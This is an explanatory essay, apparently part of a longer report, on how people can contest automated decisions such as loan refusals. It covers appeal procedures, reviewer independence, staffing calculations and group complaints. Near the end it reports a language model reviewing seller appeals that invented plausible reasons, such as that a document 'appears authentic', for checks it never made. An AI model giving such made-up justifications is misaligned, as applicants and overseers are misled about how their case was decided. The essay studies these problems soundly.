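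The form for objections must not limit people to the facts the program considered. Landau and colleagues cite a law that grants treatment if it is a "medical necessity". A patient must be able to prove the necessity with facts outside the program's criteria, just as the nurse must be able to mention her new permanent contract. Thornhill, in a comment published in Contestability, also separates correcting inaccurate data from questioning an inference or score. An applicant who accepts that she owes a small telephone bill can still object that the debt is weak evidence of whether she will repay a loan.

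At this point the objection should only have to meet Huang and Grote's triggering standard, and the reviewer can ask for proof later. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the organisation should bear the burden of proving that its decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. So if neither side could explain the 12% estimate, the nurse would win unless the lender had another justification.

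The reviewer needs independence as well as power. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), lists independence among the qualities to examine, along with authority, competence, capacity and diligence. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) suggests that private companies put appeals in a structurally separate unit and guarantee its reviewers access to material about the model when the reasons for a decision depend on it. An employee is in a weak position to reverse a loan refusal if they need the lending department's permission to see how the score was produced, or if their manager is responsible for the refusal.

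The lender's reply should address the nurse's objection. For example, the lender could explain that the account was in another person's name, so it has deleted the debt, rerun the application and approved the loan. A reply that "we have carefully reviewed your application and confirm our decision" would fit any letter she sent. The reviewer may instead accept that the debt is not hers but refuse the loan because she has not been in her job long. She has had no chance to answer that reason, so the lender should let her see the relevant data and respond before the refusal becomes final. Otherwise the lender could replace each reason she refutes with a new one.

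The ombudsman or regulator who hears an outside appeal should receive the whole record, including the data, the objection and the reply. Without it, the outside body may have to rule by default, as Appeals Centre Europe usually did. The record also lets the outside body check whether the lender's reasons changed.

Correcting the system may mean switching it off. Landau and colleagues want agencies to build in an "off-ramp", a way to stop automating decisions if people prove unable to contest them properly. They admit that stopping is a very hard decision after an agency has spent heavily on development. It is harder still if the agency has dismissed the employees who used to decide the cases, so an off-ramp requires keeping some of them.

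### Contesting a system before it decides

Almada argued in *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) that a right to human intervention after the decision has practical limits, because people may lack the information they need to use it and the person who intervenes may introduce new biases. He therefore wants organisations to make contestability a requirement at every stage of a system's life, so that affected people could dispute the assumptions behind a system while its designers can still change them. A tenants' association, for instance, could have warned the nurse's lender that matching debts by address would attribute previous tenants' debts to new tenants.

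*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) turns such ideas into a framework, based on a review of research published between 2016 and 2021. The framework has five features: built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. One possible safeguard is a second automated system, outside the organisation's control, that checks each decision and sends disagreements to a human. The framework also lists six practices for developers and operators, such as debating with affected groups how a model should represent them, and monitoring the system after launch. Alfrink and colleagues present the framework as preliminary and leave testing in particular fields to later work.

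Professionals who use an automated system can also be the ones who contest it. *Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2020) discusses lawyers who use software to find relevant documents for a lawsuit, and argues that they should question the software as they work instead of relying on costly legal remedies afterwards. It draws on the work of Hirsch and colleagues, who designed a system for assessing psychotherapy and concluded that users should be able to trace each prediction back through the system's reasoning and record their disagreement. Mulligan and colleagues also want professionals to set thresholds themselves rather than accept the software's defaults. They call contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques".

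A loan officer with such a tool might doubt that one small bill should decide an application, and so prevent a wrong refusal before the nurse hears of it. But the officer could not know that the bill belonged to somebody else. Questioning by professionals can therefore make appeals less frequent but cannot replace them.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, focus on the affected person's own right to contest a decision and sort contestation procedures into four types. A contestation rule fixes details such as deadlines in advance, while a contestation standard grants the right and leaves the details to others. Either can establish just a process, or also the grounds on which a person can win. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

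| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The lender must answer a challenge within 14 days | The lender must answer within 14 days and reverse any refusal caused by another person's debt |
| Standard | The applicant may contest the refusal | The applicant may contest a refusal that relies on inaccurate data |

Article 22(3) of the GDPR comes closest to a standard that covers only the process, since it gives a right to contest a decision but sets no deadline and lists no grounds on which a challenge must succeed. Each industry can work out a suitable procedure, but a company can also delay without clearly breaking the law. A rule is better for an applicant without a lawyer, because she can see for herself that the lender has missed a deadline. A list of grounds should end with a general one, because legislators cannot foresee every error.

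Landau and colleagues advise the agencies that buy and run these systems. Their 17 recommendations include writing contestability into supplier contracts, training the officials who decide appeals, and testing the appeal procedure on realistic cases before launch. A lender could run such a test by planting a false debt in 50 invented files, giving the refusal notices to 50 volunteers, and counting how many find the error. Landau and colleagues wanted the US government to adopt binding standards building on a 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump has since revoked that order.

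Organisations have tried parts of these proposals more often than whole proposals. Kaminski and Urban studied procedures already in use, including those for disputing credit card charges and online copyright claims in the US, so private companies can handle challenges in large numbers. The broader design frameworks have no comparable record of use. Schmude and colleagues note that few best practices exist for implementing contestability. AppealMod is an exception, because its designers tested it in a randomised experiment, but it covers only one stage of the procedure.

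### How many reviewers it takes

Human review of every challenge "could simply be far too much work for a team of people", according to Pursuit, a University of Melbourne publication. The number of reviewers depends on how many people object and how long each case takes. Suppose an organisation makes one million decisions a month, people contest 4% of them, and a review takes 25 minutes:

1,000,000 × 0.04 × 25 minutes = 1,000,000 minutes ≈ 16,700 hours

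If each reviewer has 150 working hours a month for cases, the organisation needs about 111 reviewers. At €30 an hour, they would cost about €500,000 a month, or 50 cents per decision, not counting managers and offices. That adds little to the cost of an €8,000 loan, but it may be more than a platform earns from a typical post.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L is the review time each one needs and C is the time reviewers have. If V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip cases or hurry. With 18 reviewers instead of 111, the organisation could give each challenge only about four minutes, which is what court staff in Los Angeles spend on a default judgment. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less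 likely to be valid. A hurried reviewer of loan refusals would probably make the opposite error and uphold too many, because upholding a refusal takes the least work.

The organisation can change the sum in several ways. The figures below are assumptions, except for the 70%, which is the share of appeals that users abandoned in the AppealMod experiment.

| Arrangement | Cases to review each month | Hours | Reviewers |
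|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40,000 at 25 minutes | 16,700 | 111 |
| Better notices: 6% of people object, but cases are easier to settle | 60,000 at 18 minutes | 18,000 | 120 |
| Random check of 2,000 uncontested decisions | 42,000 at 25 minutes | 17,500 | 117 |
| 5,000 challenges with one cause, handled as a group | 35,000 at 25 minutes, plus 450 hours for the group | 15,000 | 100 |
| A demanding form, which 70% of people abandon | 12,000 at 25 minutes | 5,000 | 33 |
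| Human review of every decision | 1,000,000 at 25 minutes | 416,700 | 2,778 |

Better notices save time on each case because people send the right document and identify the disputed entry. They may also encourage more people to object. In this example, the organisation needs nine more reviewers but hears 20,000 more challenges. Random checks require six reviewers and reveal errors that nobody reported.

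A demanding appeal form looks like the solution that takes the least of reviewers' time, and there is experimental evidence for it. Atreja and colleagues tested AppealMod for four months in a Reddit community of more than 29 million users, where human volunteers decide on bans and appeals. They randomly assigned some appellants to fill in a form before a moderator would see their message. The form asked them to describe their behaviour, explain the rule they had broken, and choose which of five comments the community should allow. About 70% gave up, including 91.3% of those whose appeals contained abusive language. Moderators saw only 30% of this group's appeals but granted roughly as many as in the control group.

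This is encouraging for volunteers who face abuse, but a lender should be careful about copying it. Although the totals were similar, different kinds of people may have won, because some users with good cases may have given up while the additional information helped others succeed. Moderators also wanted to know whether a banned user had reflected on his behaviour, but a person wrongly refused a loan has nothing to regret. Many of the disabled people in the Idaho case could not read their notices, let alone complete a demanding form. A lender's form should therefore ask only for what the reviewer needs, and people who struggle with it should be able to get help.

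### Complaints by groups

Most appeal procedures handle each decision separately, even if hundreds of people have the same complaint. Alfrink and colleagues recommend letting groups obtain explanations and challenge decisions together, or letting a third party such as a consumer association represent them. They also mention publishing individual appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. An organisation would have to remove personal details before publishing them.

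In the staffing example, 5,000 of the 40,000 challenges concern debts of previous tenants. Reviewing them one by one takes about 2,080 hours. A team could instead spend 200 hours investigating how the credit bureau matches debts to people, then three minutes applying the result to each case, for a total of 450 hours. That saves the work of 11 reviewers in the first month, and more afterwards if the bureau stops making the mistake.

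Handling cases as a group can create new errors. Some of the 5,000 people may owe the money, and others may have a second objection that the investigation did not cover. The lender therefore has to let people take their case out of the group, and whoever does the three-minute check has to look for signs that a case differs from the rest. A group complaint works better for a shared cause, such as a faulty matching rule, than for a dispute about one person's circumstances.

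### When a program decides the appeal

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that a public agency use AI to tell claimants which additional evidence would strengthen their case, and which deadlines and steps apply. This would help people object when they cannot afford a lawyer. The agency would need safeguards against manipulation from within the agency, so that the AI gives the actual reasons for a decision, not a justification written to discourage appeals.

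Such help would also increase the number of challenges. If the share of contested decisions rose from 4% to 12%, the organisation would need 333 reviewers. Naito calculates that a workload growing by 30% a year would catch up with a doubled staff in only 2.6 years. His argument is about fields such as patents, where anyone can submit any amount of material. It applies less to a lender, because applicants cannot appeal against more decisions than the lender makes. Capping the work that enters review, as he proposes, would be unfair here because the nurse would wait longer whenever other people complained. The lender can instead reduce challenges by correcting the faults that cause them.

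It could also let software decide the appeals. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system for handling online sellers' appeals against account restrictions. Two of the three researchers work for Amazon. On the platform they studied, a first reviewer screens appeals and a second re-examines the rejected ones. The second reviewer often reverses a rejection because she has made additional checks, such as confirming an invoice with the supplier, rather than because she reasons better about the same documents.

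An ordinary language model, which could not make these checks, agreed with the second reviewers in 70.8% of test cases. It tended to invent plausible reasons, such as that a document "appears authentic". Du and colleagues then required their system to link each conclusion to a particular check, and let it ask for more information if nobody had made that check. Agreement rose to 87.5%, and to 95.8% once the system could also consult earlier cases. In actual use, agreement was 96.3%. But the offline test had fewer than 30 cases, and the system and a human reviewer can agree and both be wrong.

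The obvious objection is that people who distrust an automated decision would receive another one. Naito argues that a fallible program used to check another program needs checking too. A person who signs off its results without that check certifies something that nobody has reviewed. Drawing on Sarra's view of contestation as an exchange of arguments, Alfrink and colleagues also object that a program can show how it reached a result but cannot properly justify it.

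Naito's objection is strongest when the second program reads the same file as the first, because it would find the same telephone bill in the nurse's record and confirm the refusal. The objection is weaker if the program obtains new evidence. Once the telephone company has confirmed that the account was not the nurse's, a computer can delete the bill, rerun the application and approve the loan without anyone exercising judgement. Contesting a proven data error may therefore need very little human intervention. But an applicant who argues that such a small debt should not decide a loan needs somebody who can defend the rule or make an exception to it.

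The lender could therefore allow the program to grant an appeal or request a document, but not to reject an appeal. Du and colleagues report that their system did not wrongly reinstate any sellers, which suggests that a cautious program can be trusted with some approvals. If the lender's program granted 12,000 of the 40,000 appeals, the lender would need about 78 reviewers instead of 111. Reviewers should read the applicant's objection before they see the program's assessment, so that the assessment does not bias them against the applicant. Employees should also check a sample of the approvals, because people will learn which documents the program accepts and some will forge them.
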